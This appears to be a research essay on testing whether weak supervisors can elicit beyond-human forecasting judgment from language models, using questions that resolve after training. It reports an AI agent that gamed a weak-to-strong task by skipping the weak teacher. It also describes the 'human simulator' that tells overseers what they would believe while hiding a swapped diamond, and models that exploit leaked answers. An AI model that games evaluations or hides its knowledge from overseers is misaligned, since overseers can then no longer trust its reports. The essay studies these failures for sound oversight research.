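# Forecasting questions that resolve after training as a test of beyond-human elicitation

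## What the method is and the ideas it depends on

Researchers can use forecasting questions to test whether people can get good judgment out of an AI model whose judgment may be better than their own. They train a strong language model on probability forecasts from a less able source, such as a group of people or a smaller model. They then ask the trained model questions whose answers aren't known yet, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June, and later compare its probabilities with what happened. If the model forecasts more accurately than the source it learned from, the training may have brought out ability that the source lacked.

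Elicitation means getting a model to give the best answer it already can, rather than teaching it something new. The less able forecaster is called the weak supervisor, its forecasts are the weak labels, and the stronger model that learns from them is the student.

### Why human labels stop working

AI companies turn a raw language model into a usable assistant largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of intricate code. No human reviewer can reliably judge whether such code does what the user asked or is safe to run, so a reviewer's approval is weak evidence of either.

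Suppose a model gives a drug trial a 20% chance of success, but the supervising doctor expects it to succeed and labels the model's forecast wrong. The forecast may be wrong, or the model may have found something in the dosing data that the doctor missed. The label is the same in either case. The more accurate the model is compared with the doctor, the more often the label is the mistake when the two disagree. A perfect score on a test with human labels therefore shows only that the model has reproduced those labels, including their errors.

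*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) covers one family of checks that need no answer key, in which researchers look for contradictions in a model's answers. For example, the probabilities a model gives for an event happening and not happening may not add up to 100%. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but a lack of contradictions proves much less, since a model that imitated a level-headed person would produce few of them.

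### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns and his co-authors, then at OpenAI, studied the problem on existing models by using a small model in place of the humans. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task, then used its predictions on new examples, including the wrong ones, as weak labels to train a much larger model from the GPT-4 family. They also trained the large model on the correct answers to estimate the best it could do. Their measure of success, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the fraction of the gap between the small model's performance and this estimate that the large model closes when trained on the weak labels.

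A student model trained on flawed labels could simply learn the flaws. The hope is that a large model has already formed a good representation of the task from the text it was first trained on, so the labels only need to identify the task.

The results were encouraging but varied by task. With a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language benchmarks. That rose to nearly 80% when the researchers added a training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. On chess puzzles, students trained by the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered around 10%.

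All of these figures depend on having the correct answers. Burns and colleagues point out that no such answers will exist for tasks humans cannot evaluate, and that they checked their methods against the true answers many times during development, though they held back GPT-4 and about half the language tasks. In one of their side experiments, students tended to improve early in training and then get worse as they picked up the supervisor's errors. Stopping when accuracy on the true answers peaked raised the share recovered on language tasks by 15 percentage points over training to the end, but a supervisor without those answers could not tell when to stop.

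Such a supervisor also cannot assume that the student has improved at all, because without an answer key one can observe only that the two models disagree. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a weak model on ordinary images, then trained a student on its labels for corrupted images. For 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, report a similar reversal on a benchmark of yes-or-no reading questions, where the supervisor scored 64.9% and a student trained with an auxiliary confidence term scored 62.2%.

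The most striking progress since 2023 depends even more on access to the correct answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine AI agents to search for better training methods on a chat-preference task. Two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after a week of tuning, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes an agent that noticed that the most common answer to each maths problem was usually right and skipped the weak teacher. The team disqualified such entries. When the team tried one of the agents' leading methods on a production model, the gain was within the noise. A high PGR of this kind is good evidence about one dataset but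 weaker evidence that the method would work where nobody has the answers.

Burns and his co-authors also give two reasons why using a small model as a stand-in for human supervisors may make elicitation look too easy. First, a large model trained on human writing will be very good at predicting what people say, but it was not trained to mimic small models, so it is less likely to copy a small model's answers than a human's. Second, the large model has probably already read something close to the right answers, written by capable people, whereas no text would contain knowledge beyond the human level. Human forecasts of future events address both points because the supervisors are people and the answers did not exist when the model was trained.

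### Reporting what a human would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the worry about copying a precise form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, before the weak-to-strong experiment. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after any given sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose predicted footage looks good. Some sequences are far too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a convincing fake while the footage still looked perfect.

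To predict that footage correctly, the system must somehow have taken the swap into account. In that sense it "knows" about the fake, but the knowledge is latent, meaning that it affects the prediction without appearing in the output. The obvious approach is therefore to train an add-on, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, using easy cases in which people are sure of the answer.

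Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The direct translator answers from the system's own model of events, while the human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the footage. They agree on easy cases, so training does not favor the honest one. Their answers differ only when the person would be wrong. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposed solutions, illustrates this with two worlds whose footage is identical, one with the diamond still in place and one without. The human simulator has to answer "yes" in both, while the direct translator answers "yes" where the diamond is in place and "no" where it is not.

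Labelling mistakes strengthen the pressure toward the human simulator, because it reproduces them and gets the better training score. The discussion under *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes another pressure in the same direction. Many sentences can correctly answer one question, and to match the label a model has to predict which of them a person would write, which takes a fair understanding of how people think. Forecasting removes most of that second pressure because a probability is just a number, but predictable human errors remain.

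A test that uses human labels can't expose the human simulator, because the simulator predicts those labels. Christiano and colleagues observe that training would favour the direct translator if the labels recorded what really happened in cases that would fool a human observer. Such labels are hard to get in their example of a diamond monitored by a camera, but for future events they become available once the outcome is known.

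### Questions that the world answers later

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, sum up the method's appeal as "Time creates free supervision." Grading a forecast takes no special ability, because someone only has to check later whether the event took place.

An example modelled on the questions in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated forecasting test, illustrates four terms for timing. The question is whether a named conflict database will record at least 10% more protests in Niger in May than in February. The model's training text ends on 31 January, its training cutoff, and it is supposed to have seen nothing from after that date. On 1 March, the forecast date, the model gives a probability, and it may use only information published before then. The question's resolution comes on 31 May, when the database's counts settle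 it as yes or no. The horizon is the 91 days between the forecast date and resolution. *ForecastBench* uses horizons from 7 days to 10 years.

The training cutoff is the least reliable of these dates. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes cutoffs as "more of a guideline than a guarantee", because models have some knowledge of later events. The safe approach is to have the model forecast events that have not happened yet, whatever the developer says about the training data.

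Questions that resolve after training test judgment under uncertainty. A model can pass a history exam because the answers were in its training text. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) points out that events that have not happened yet are not in any training text, so the model has to generalise. Recall still helps, since a forecaster who remembers how many protests Niger usually has will do better than one who does not. But the answer itself cannot be recalled, so the forecaster has to weigh incomplete evidence and decide how uncertain to be.

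### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of the individual scores, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 on every question, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster with no information.

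The score has a property that the whole method relies on: a forecaster who wants a low score does best, on average, by stating what they really believe. Suppose they believe the event has probability p and report f. Their expected score is

E[(f − o)²] = p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

= (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on the reported probability f, and the first is zero only when f = p. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects 0.21 from reporting 70% and a worse 0.25 from reporting 90%, the same as from reporting 50%. Statisticians call a score strictly proper when, as here, forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe.

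The leftover term, p(1 − p), comes from chance that no forecaster can remove, so a single result can be misleading. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses the example of rolling a six with a fair die. The right forecast is one in six, but if a six comes up, that forecast scores 0.69, much worse than the 0.01 for a foolish forecast of 90%. For most real events, we see only the one outcome and never learn the true probability. Honest forecasting gives the best score over many questions, though it can easily do worse than a bad forecast on a handful.

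A forecaster needs two skills to get a low Brier score. One is calibration, meaning that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The other is telling apart the events that will happen from those that will not. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that explains both to the model and calls the second "resolution", but "discrimination" is a clearer name because "resolution" also means the settling of a question. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another says 80% on 20 days out of 70 and 10% on the other 50, and it rains on 16 of the 20 and 5 of the 50. That forecaster is equally well calibrated but scores 0.11.

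By the same algebra, training on human forecasts rewards simulating humans. When a student learns from weak labels by squared error, a human forecast y takes the place of the outcome o. The expected error is then (f − E[y])² plus the variance of y, so the best strategy is to report E[y], the forecast one would expect from a human. The logarithmic loss, which is more common in training, has its minimum at the same point.

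Suppose the information in a strong model supports a probability of 30% for some event, and people would say 60%. If answers are scored by squared error against human labels, a human simulator reports 60% and scores a perfect 0, while a model that reports its own 30% scores 0.09. If they are scored against the outcome instead, and 30% is right, the expected score is 0.21 for the honest model and 0.30 for the human simulator, so the human simulator is now worse by 0.09.

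This reversal happens only when the model's own estimate is better than the human one. When the model has nothing to add, a human simulator and an honest reporter get the same score. A student that only matches its supervisors may therefore be copying them, or it may have nothing to add. Training a copy of the model on real outcomes helps to separate these cases. Outcomes also settle only questions whose answers become visible. Whether the camera will show a diamond on Friday resolves on Friday, but a good enough fake may never be discovered. A student that forecasts honestly might still mislead about the fake, and no resolved question can rule that out.

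### What counts as beyond-human

In a test of this kind, "beyond-human" means more accurate than the best human forecasts of the same questions, made on the same date with comparable information. Without these conditions, a model could appear to win because it was compared with weaker forecasters, given easier questions, or allowed to forecast later or with more information.

The student's forecasts have to be compared with the best human forecasts because a student can beat its supervisors without exceeding human judgment. If it learns from many individual forecasts, it drifts toward their expected value, as the algebra above shows, and averaging cancels much of the noise in individual opinions. Such a student could outperform most of the people who trained it using only information they collectively had. Christiano and his co-authors raise a subtler possibility, a reporter that simulates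 a human who reasons unusually well. In forecasting, that reporter would beat ordinary people but have no insight beyond that of the best human forecasters. Karger and colleagues therefore collect forecasts separately from the general public and from superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI systems with professionals it has selected.

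The model and the human forecasters have to answer the same questions because of the p(1 − p) term. Questions whose answers are nearly certain yield low Brier scores for everybody, so a model's 0.10 on one set and a superforecaster's 0.18 on another don't show who is better.

Forecasting gets easier as resolution approaches and news comes in, so it matters when forecasts are made. The organisers of ForecastBench draw up the questions ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people, and release the questions to AI developers 24 hours before the deadline. Human and AI forecasts have the same due date.

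The hardest condition to meet is giving the model and the human forecasters comparable information. A model may be able to search thousands of news articles in the time a person reads three, and it is debatable whether that is an unfair advantage or part of the ability being tested. Access to other people's forecasts is a clearer problem. Some models in ForecastBench received the crowd's current forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, and such a model can match the crowd by copying it. If the human forecasters can't see the same forecast, a narrow win for the model may come more from the crowd than from any ability the training elicited. Whether any AI system already exceeds human performance depends heavily on how carefully researchers measure that performance.

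## Setting up the comparison: who is trained on what

A student that forecasts better than its supervisor may have judgment that the supervisor lacks. It may also have averaged out the noise in the supervisor's labels, or have forecast just as well before it was trained on them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need several other forecasters to answer the same questions on the same forecast date.

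| Forecaster | Labels it learns from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | None in this test; its own forecasts are the weak labels | Accuracy available without the strong model |
| Prompted model | None; the strong model follows written instructions | The strong model's accuracy before training |
| Student | Weak labels | The effect of weak supervision |
| Outcome-trained model | What really happened, as 1 or 0 | An estimate of the best achievable result |
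| Shuffled-label control | Weak labels attached to the wrong questions | The effect of training as such |
| Adjusted weak labels | None; a formula averages or recalibrates the forecasts | Gains that need no strong model |
| Best humans | None | The bar for "beyond-human" |

The student, the outcome-trained model and the shuffled-label control all start as copies of the strong model. They should train on the same questions with the same background articles, so only the labels differ. The training questions must therefore have resolved already, even though the student never sees the outcomes. None of them may appear in the test.

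### What each comparison shows

If the student is more accurate than its weak supervisor, averaging may be the whole reason. Suppose three people give an event a 40%, 60% and 80% chance, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.187, but their mean forecast of 60% scores 0.160. The difference of 0.027 is the variance of the three forecasts, and it would be the same if the event had not happened. A student that learned only to predict the group's mean would beat its typical supervisor by this much. To show a gain beyond averaging, the student has to beat the mean of its labels, not just the people who wrote them.

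Pooling forecasts from weaker models can sometimes match a stronger model on real questions. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 AI models from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups that had answered the same questions. They combined forecasts from pairs of models that were each less accurate than the best model in their group. In 11 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the best model when the researchers fitted a weight to each forecast, and in all 16 groups a pair came within 5% of its Brier score. These figures overstate the typical benefit of pooling because they describe the best of many pairs, picked by test score. Across all 1,121 pairs, 28% matched or beat the best model with fitted weights and 6% did so with a simple mean.

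Peng and colleagues fitted the weights to the outcomes of half their questions, information that a student never gets from weak labels. Researchers should therefore report the simple mean and the fitted version separately. A student that beats the mean has done more than average the weak labels, and beating the fitted version as well is a harder test.

Recalibration, another fitted adjustment, replaces each stated probability with the frequency at which events given that probability happened in the past. A supervisor who says 70% about events that happen 90% of the time could improve the expected score on those questions by (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 by saying 90%. A student could make the same correction with no insight into any particular question. Peng and colleagues found that recalibrating individual models did not generally account for the gains from pooling, so a careful test includes both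 pooling and recalibration. A badly calibrated supervisor may also damage the student. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved upper and lower bounds on a student's calibration error and concluded that its supervisor needs to be well calibrated.

Testing the prompted model shows whether the strong model was already better than its supervisor before training on the supervisor's labels. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that their largest models often did about as well with five solved examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct answers. In such cases, training on weak labels has little left to elicit. If the student does worse than the prompted model, training has made a good forecaster more like its poorer supervisor.

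For that comparison to be fair, the prompted model needs the same information and answer format as the student. Turtel and colleagues applied both conditions to their untrained baselines. They also included a baseline that averages several forecasts for each event, which is worth copying because averaging can improve accuracy without any training.

The shuffled-label control helps show whether the content of the labels mattered. Researchers assign the weak labels to questions at random, so a forecast about interest rates might end up on a question about protests. The control still learns the answer format and the usual spread of human probabilities, but its labels carry no information about individual questions. If the student does no better than this control, the supervisor's opinions on particular questions contributed nothing. Beating the control is weaker evidence that they helped, because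 enough training on shuffled labels would lead any model to give every question the average label. The student therefore has to beat the prompted model as well.

*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) is a precedent for such controls. It compares fine-tuned forecasting models with the original models and with control models on 2,300 questions, to check that the fine-tuned models did not improve merely because their training text contained extra information.

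A condition with no supervisor would also be useful. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a way to fine-tune a model on labels it generates itself. On tests of maths checking, truthfulness and chat preferences, the method matched training on correct answers and beat training on crowdsourced human labels. None of these tests involved future events. If a self-labelled model forecasts as well as the student, there is no evidence from this test that the weak supervisor was needed.

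It is worth comparing the outcome-trained model with the best humans before collecting weak labels. If the model cannot beat them, the researchers have no evidence that the strong model has any beyond-human judgment on these questions. A student trained on weak labels could still surpass the humans, as this section explains later, but its failure to do so would reveal little about weak supervision.

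Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, studied students that learn linearly under squared error, the same error that the Brier score uses. They proved that none of three results implies another: a student beating the labels it was trained on, beating the best single supervisor, and matching a student trained on correct answers. They also constructed two situations that look identical without correct answers, although training on a given supervisor's labels helps in one and hurts in the other. Resolved questions supply such answers.

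### Performance gap recovered, in Brier scores

Burns and colleagues defined PGR for accuracy, where higher is better. Brier scores run the other way, so the differences change sign:

PGR = (weak − student) / (weak − outcome-trained)

The scores in the following two examples are invented. In the first, a small model is the supervisor and scores 0.180, the student scores 0.165 and the outcome-trained model scores 0.150. The PGR is 0.015 / 0.030 = 0.5. But the best humans score 0.160 on the same questions, so the student is still worse than they are. To match them, it would have to recover (0.180 − 0.160) / 0.030, or two-thirds, of the gap.

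In the second example, the best humans are the supervisor and score 0.160. The student scores 0.155, and the outcome-trained model again scores 0.150. The PGR is still 0.5 (0.005 / 0.010), but this time the student is better than the best humans.

PGR measures progress from the supervisor's level, whatever that level is. Anthropic's result of 0.97 came from a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, both small models by current standards, so it is not evidence of judgment beyond the human level. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* explains a score of 1 as the student reaching its full capability. That matches the intention behind the measure, but strictly a score of 1 means only that the student has matched the performance of one particular trained copy of itself.

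The formula also leaves out the prompted model. Suppose the strong model in the first example had scored 0.160 before training. The student, at 0.165, would still have a PGR of 0.5 even though the weak labels had made it worse.

PGR can also be negative, as it was (−0.11) for the student of Lang and colleagues that fell below its supervisor. It can be misleading when the outcome-trained model is worse than the supervisor. If the supervisor scores 0.150, the outcome-trained model 0.155 and the student 0.160, the formula gives −0.010 / −0.005 = 2, which looks excellent even though the student is the worst of the three forecasters.

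A narrow gap also makes PGR sensitive to small changes in the student's score. A shift of 0.002 moves PGR by 0.07 in the first example and by 0.2 in the second. Published results should therefore always include the Brier scores alongside PGR.

### Small models or people as the supervisor

The two examples use different test designs. In one, a small model stands in for the humans, and researchers measure human forecasters separately. In the other, real human forecasts are the labels.

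The small model is far more convenient. It can label as many questions as the researchers want, and they can choose how much weaker than the student it should be and quickly repeat the experiment when they change the training method. The drawback is that a strong model is less likely to copy the small model's mistakes than human ones. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, even though the training rewarded them for agreeing.

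Li and Cai's theory shows why this matters. In their simplest case, the student's improvement on its supervisor equals the part of the supervisor's squared error that the student cannot reproduce, minus the part of the truth that the student cannot represent. A student that can reproduce all of its supervisor's errors therefore gains nothing. Language models can probably come closer to reproducing all the errors of a human supervisor than those of a small model. The result covers only linear learners, and fine-tuning a language model is not linear, but it gives a reason to expect lower PGRs with human labels.

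Training the student on real human forecasts puts it under the pressure that the test is meant to study. But these forecasts are expensive, and the gap between good human forecasters and an outcome-trained model may be too small to measure well. The choice of forecasters also matters, because a student that learns from members of the public can beat them and still trail superforecasters. Training on less skilled forecasters can still be useful. Burns and colleagues suggest a more extreme version, in which third graders supervise the strongest models, to check whether results with small-model supervisors carry over to people.

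A sensible order is to develop the training method with a small supervisor, settle every detail, and then run it once with human labels. Any claim that the student is beyond human should rest on that final run.

### What the outcome-trained model stands for

Burns and colleagues say that the performance of a strong model trained on correct answers intuitively represents "everything the strong model knows." This is reasonable for a reading test, which a capable model can already do, but training on forecasting outcomes may teach the model something new.

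*Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a language model that searched the web, read pages and then forecast the outcomes of questions drawn from more than 2,100 that had resolved on the prediction market Polymarket. Training rewarded good Brier scores. During training, the model's average number of search attempts per forecast fell from 3.8 to 2.25 and its calibration improved by 30–40%. The model may have learned to search better, or training may have brought out a discipline it already had, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone.

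The line between elicitation and learning is blurred even in theory. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) proved that, under their assumptions, a simple two-layer network can improve by training on a weaker network's outputs. The strong network starts with information about the general region in which the relevant feature lies, but not the feature itself. It finds the feature by training on the weak outputs, and the number of examples it needs depends on the size of that region rather than on the much larger space of all inputs. This supports the optimistic view that weak labels can bring out what a model has partly learned. Awano and Suzuki call the process elicitation, but the network did not have the exact feature beforehand, so others could fairly call it learning.

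If outcome training teaches new skills, the outcome-trained model is too high a ceiling for the comparison. The student may then show a low PGR even if it gave the best answers it already could. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving every model the same fixed set of articles for each question, so that training can't improve how the models search. The models could still learn to weigh evidence better.

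The bar can also be too low, because outcomes are noisy labels. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a kind of event has a 70% chance of happening, and that individual people forecast 60% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The expected squared distance of one human forecast from the true probability is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, where the first term is the people's shared bias and the second is the spread among them. For one outcome, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Averaging over similar questions removes the noise in the outcomes but not the bias in the human forecasts, so the average outcome becomes the more accurate estimate after about 20 questions. Real questions are seldom that similar, so the number needed may be much larger. With too few resolved questions, a student trained on human forecasts could beat the outcome-trained model, which would give a PGR above 1.

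*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports a small reversal of this kind among reward models, which predict which answers people will prefer. Its best weakly supervised student was on average 0.11 percentage points more accurate than a reference model trained on correct labels. On a different kind of test data, the student trailed a model trained on that kind of data by 5.45 points, of which only 0.23 came from the weak labels and the rest from the change of data. A forecasting model always trains on past questions and is tested on later ones, so the student and the outcome-trained model need training questions from the same period. Otherwise PGR will reflect the effect of time as well as the quality of the labels.

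### Elicited and complementary knowledge

The supervisor may also know things that the strong model does not. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, called this complementary knowledge and tried to separate it from elicitation. They tested all 12 pairings of four weak models (roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters) and three strong models (7 to 9 billion) on 15 language tasks converted to two-way choices. In each run, the weak model learned from correct answers to half of the training questions, then labelled the other half for the strong model. Another copy of the strong model, trained on the same correct answers as the weak model, served as the usual ceiling.

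Averaged over the 180 runs, the strong model began at 75.1% accuracy, and the weak supervisor had 79.2%. The student reached 82.5% and the ceiling model 86.3%. These averages give a PGR of about 0.46.

Goel and colleagues then split the test questions according to whether the weak supervisor and the ceiling model had answered them correctly:

- Where only the ceiling model was right, the student got 71.9% right. Its supervisor was wrong on these questions, so the researchers credit elicitation.
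- Where only the weak supervisor was right, the student got 42.2% right. They credit complementary knowledge, since even training on correct answers had not led the strong model to these answers.
- Where both were wrong, the student got about 12% right. Retraining on a different random half of the data changes around 11% of answers, so this is roughly what luck would produce.

The 42.2% is well above that chance level, which is hard to explain without some transfer from the supervisor. The student also gained more on tasks where it and its supervisor tended to make different mistakes, although the correlation between similarity and gain weakened from −0.85 to −0.35 once the researchers controlled for the difference in their accuracy.

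Goel and colleagues conclude that the usual ceiling is too low. If a question counts as solvable whenever either model gets it right, the ceiling rises to 89.2% and the same student's PGR falls to 0.33. This ceiling is generous, because reaching it would mean knowing which model to believe on every question. The averages may also be too favorable, since the researchers dropped three weaker supervisors after finding that students sometimes got worse under them.

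Human forecasters could well know things the student does not. Someone who lives in Niger may understand how protests start there in a way that no news article explains, and the student might pick up some of this from that person's forecasts. If it combined this with its own judgment, it could beat both the best humans and the outcome-trained model. It would be a useful forecaster, but because part of its advantage would come from what people taught it, its success would be weaker evidence that people can draw out judgment they do not have.

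Goel and colleagues' sorting method does not apply directly to forecasting, because a single forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong. Researchers can instead pool the weak supervisor's forecasts with those of the outcome-trained model, using weights fitted on earlier questions. If the pooled forecasts are more accurate than the outcome-trained model's own, the supervisor probably has information that the model lacks, and some of the student's gain may have come from that information.

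### Reading the pattern of results

The table below applies only if the differences are too large to be chance, and establishing that takes many questions. Several of the controls narrow down the possible explanations but don't show which one is correct.

| Result | Optimistic reading | Pessimistic reading | Control that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student beats the weak supervisor | The student used judgment that the supervisor lacks | It averaged out noise or corrected poor calibration | Averaged and recalibrated weak labels |
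| Student beats the adjusted weak labels | Weak labels drew out the strong model's ability | The strong model was already this good | Prompted model, including the average of several of its forecasts |
| Student beats the prompted model | The supervisor's forecasts showed the model how to use what it knows | Any training in the answer format would have helped as much | Shuffled-label control |
| Student beats the prompted model and the shuffled-label control | The labels elicited existing ability | The supervisor passed on knowledge that the model lacked | Supervisor's forecasts pooled with the outcome-trained model's |
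| Student only matches the weak supervisor | The strong model has nothing to add on these questions | The student copies its supervisor and hides better judgment | Outcome-trained model |
| Student falls well short of the outcome-trained model | Outcome training taught a new skill, and the student already gives its best existing answers | Weak supervision left existing ability unused | Retraining of both models with the same fixed articles, so that neither can learn to search |
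| Student matches or beats the outcome-trained model | Weak supervision recovered everything available | Too few outcomes made the ceiling too low | Outcome-trained models given more and more resolved questions |
| Student beats the best humans | People drew out judgment better than their own | The student had more information, or outcomes leaked into its training | Live test with the same forecast date and the same sources for everyone |

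## Choosing questions and keeping their answers out of the model

All the comparisons so far depend on no forecaster already knowing the answers. If the student has read about an election result, its good score on that election reflects memory, and the researchers will wrongly conclude that weak supervision elicited good judgment.

### Live tests and backtests

In a live test, every forecaster commits to a probability before the event happens, so there is no outcome to leak. But a question with a 90-day horizon takes 90 days to score, and a researcher who changes the training method has to wait another 90 days to learn whether the change helped. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) add in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that models tested in different months answer different questions, which makes their scores hard to compare.

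In a backtest, researchers ask the model about events that have already resolved and withhold everything published after the forecast date. They can score the forecasts the same day, but the answers already exist and can reach the model in many ways. Training needs resolved questions anyway, so a sensible design uses past questions for training and trying out methods, and new questions for the final result.

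Clean backtest questions are getting scarcer. They must have resolved between the model's training cutoff and today, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* documents that developers now release models sooner after the cutoff and replace them faster. If the cutoff was only four months ago, no clean question can have a horizon longer than four months. Many of the available questions are also poor. Manifold, a play-money prediction site, resolved between 1,000 and 6,000 questions a month in the second half of 2024, but more than half had fewer than 12 forecasters, and some asked, for example, whether the person posting would lift weights that day.

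Question sources also lean toward particular topics. Polymarket has many questions about sports and cryptocurrency prices, and a student that beats people at forecasting those may not beat them at forecasting the results of drug trials. Researchers should choose the mix of topics before they see any scores.

### What the model has already read

OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff of the GPT-4o model it released in August 2024. In an experiment in *Pitfalls*, GPT-4o was asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023 and said there was no public record of a meeting. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, which became public only on 8 November. It may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. Either way, a model's claim not to know about an event is poor evidence that it doesn't.

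Developers also continue training a model after it has been trained on its main body of text, and the published cutoff may cover only that text. The preference data used to turn the model into an assistant can date from months later and include some news. The instructions that a company places before each conversation can also reveal answers. Those for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly stated that Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

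The release date is a safer boundary than the stated training cutoff, since a model whose weights stay fixed can't have been trained on anything later. A buffer of a few months after the cutoff may also be enough, but the gap between cutoff and release has been shrinking, so the two rules now give similar dates.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers can use older questions by telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date. They gave nine models about 470 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and told each model to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Around 200 of the questions resolved before the earliest of the nine models' training cutoffs, so every model had probably read the answers. The rest resolved after the latest cutoff.

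If the instruction had worked, the models would have scored about the same on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% on business questions and 33% on politics and geopolitics, possibly because models retain more about heavily reported events. Having the models reason step by step made little further difference. More than 98% of their written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the imposed date, yet they still forecast the old questions better. The three models trained specifically to reason had the fewest such references in their reasoning but a larger gap, 0.097 in Brier score against 0.067 for the other six.

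The older questions might simply have been easier. To check, Li and colleagues took questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell within the training period of DeepSeek-V3.2 but after the cutoff of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions too recent for either model's training data, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead, at 0.21 against 0.23, so DeepSeek's lead on the 2024 questions did not come from greater general ability. This is only one pair of models, but the effect is large. A few months of extra training data improved the score by 0.068, more than twice the 0.030 that separated the weak supervisor from the outcome-trained model in the first invented example of the previous section.

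### What the model can look up

Forecasting systems usually do better when they can search the web, so most backtests allow it and rely on a search engine's date filter to hide later pages. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the Google and DuckDuckGo filters on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. They retrieved around 100 pages per question, all supposedly older than the question, and had an AI judge rate how much each page revealed about the answer. At least one page gave the answer away for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Including pages with strong hints raises these figures to 71% and 81%.

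The leaks took several forms. One question, opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile-tracking page dated 2017 but updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article that was harmless itself but had a sidebar linking to a story about a launch in December 2023. For a question about new NATO members, the search returned a page that gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining in 2023, so a second filter on the page's own date would have missed it. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran up to 2025 without a war, which answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

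To measure how much leaks help, El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, different sets of pages for 93 questions whose answers had leaked. Its score improved from 0.244 with no pages to 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with the pages that leaked badly, so nearly all of its apparent skill on these questions came from the leaks. The researchers picked questions with a known leak and used the same model as judge and forecaster, so the experiment measures how much a leak helps when there is one, not how far off a typical backtest is.

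In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) at the investment firm Bridgewater estimated a much lower rate, with about 1.65% of their system's search results revealing later information. In one case, a query limited to July 2024 returned a July 2025 share price from a live widget. The two audits' rates are closer than they look, because this one is a share of results and the other is a share of questions with at least one leak among a hundred results. If leaks fell at random, a rate of 1.65% would put at least one among 100 results for 81% of questions.

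Some models exploit leaks more than others. In the Bridgewater comparison, gpt-oss-120b at first looked like the best forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.120 for the runner-up. Alur and colleagues then found that 17% of its search queries had returned later information, affecting 57% of the questions. Choosing a model by its backtest score can therefore mean choosing the one best at finding leaks.

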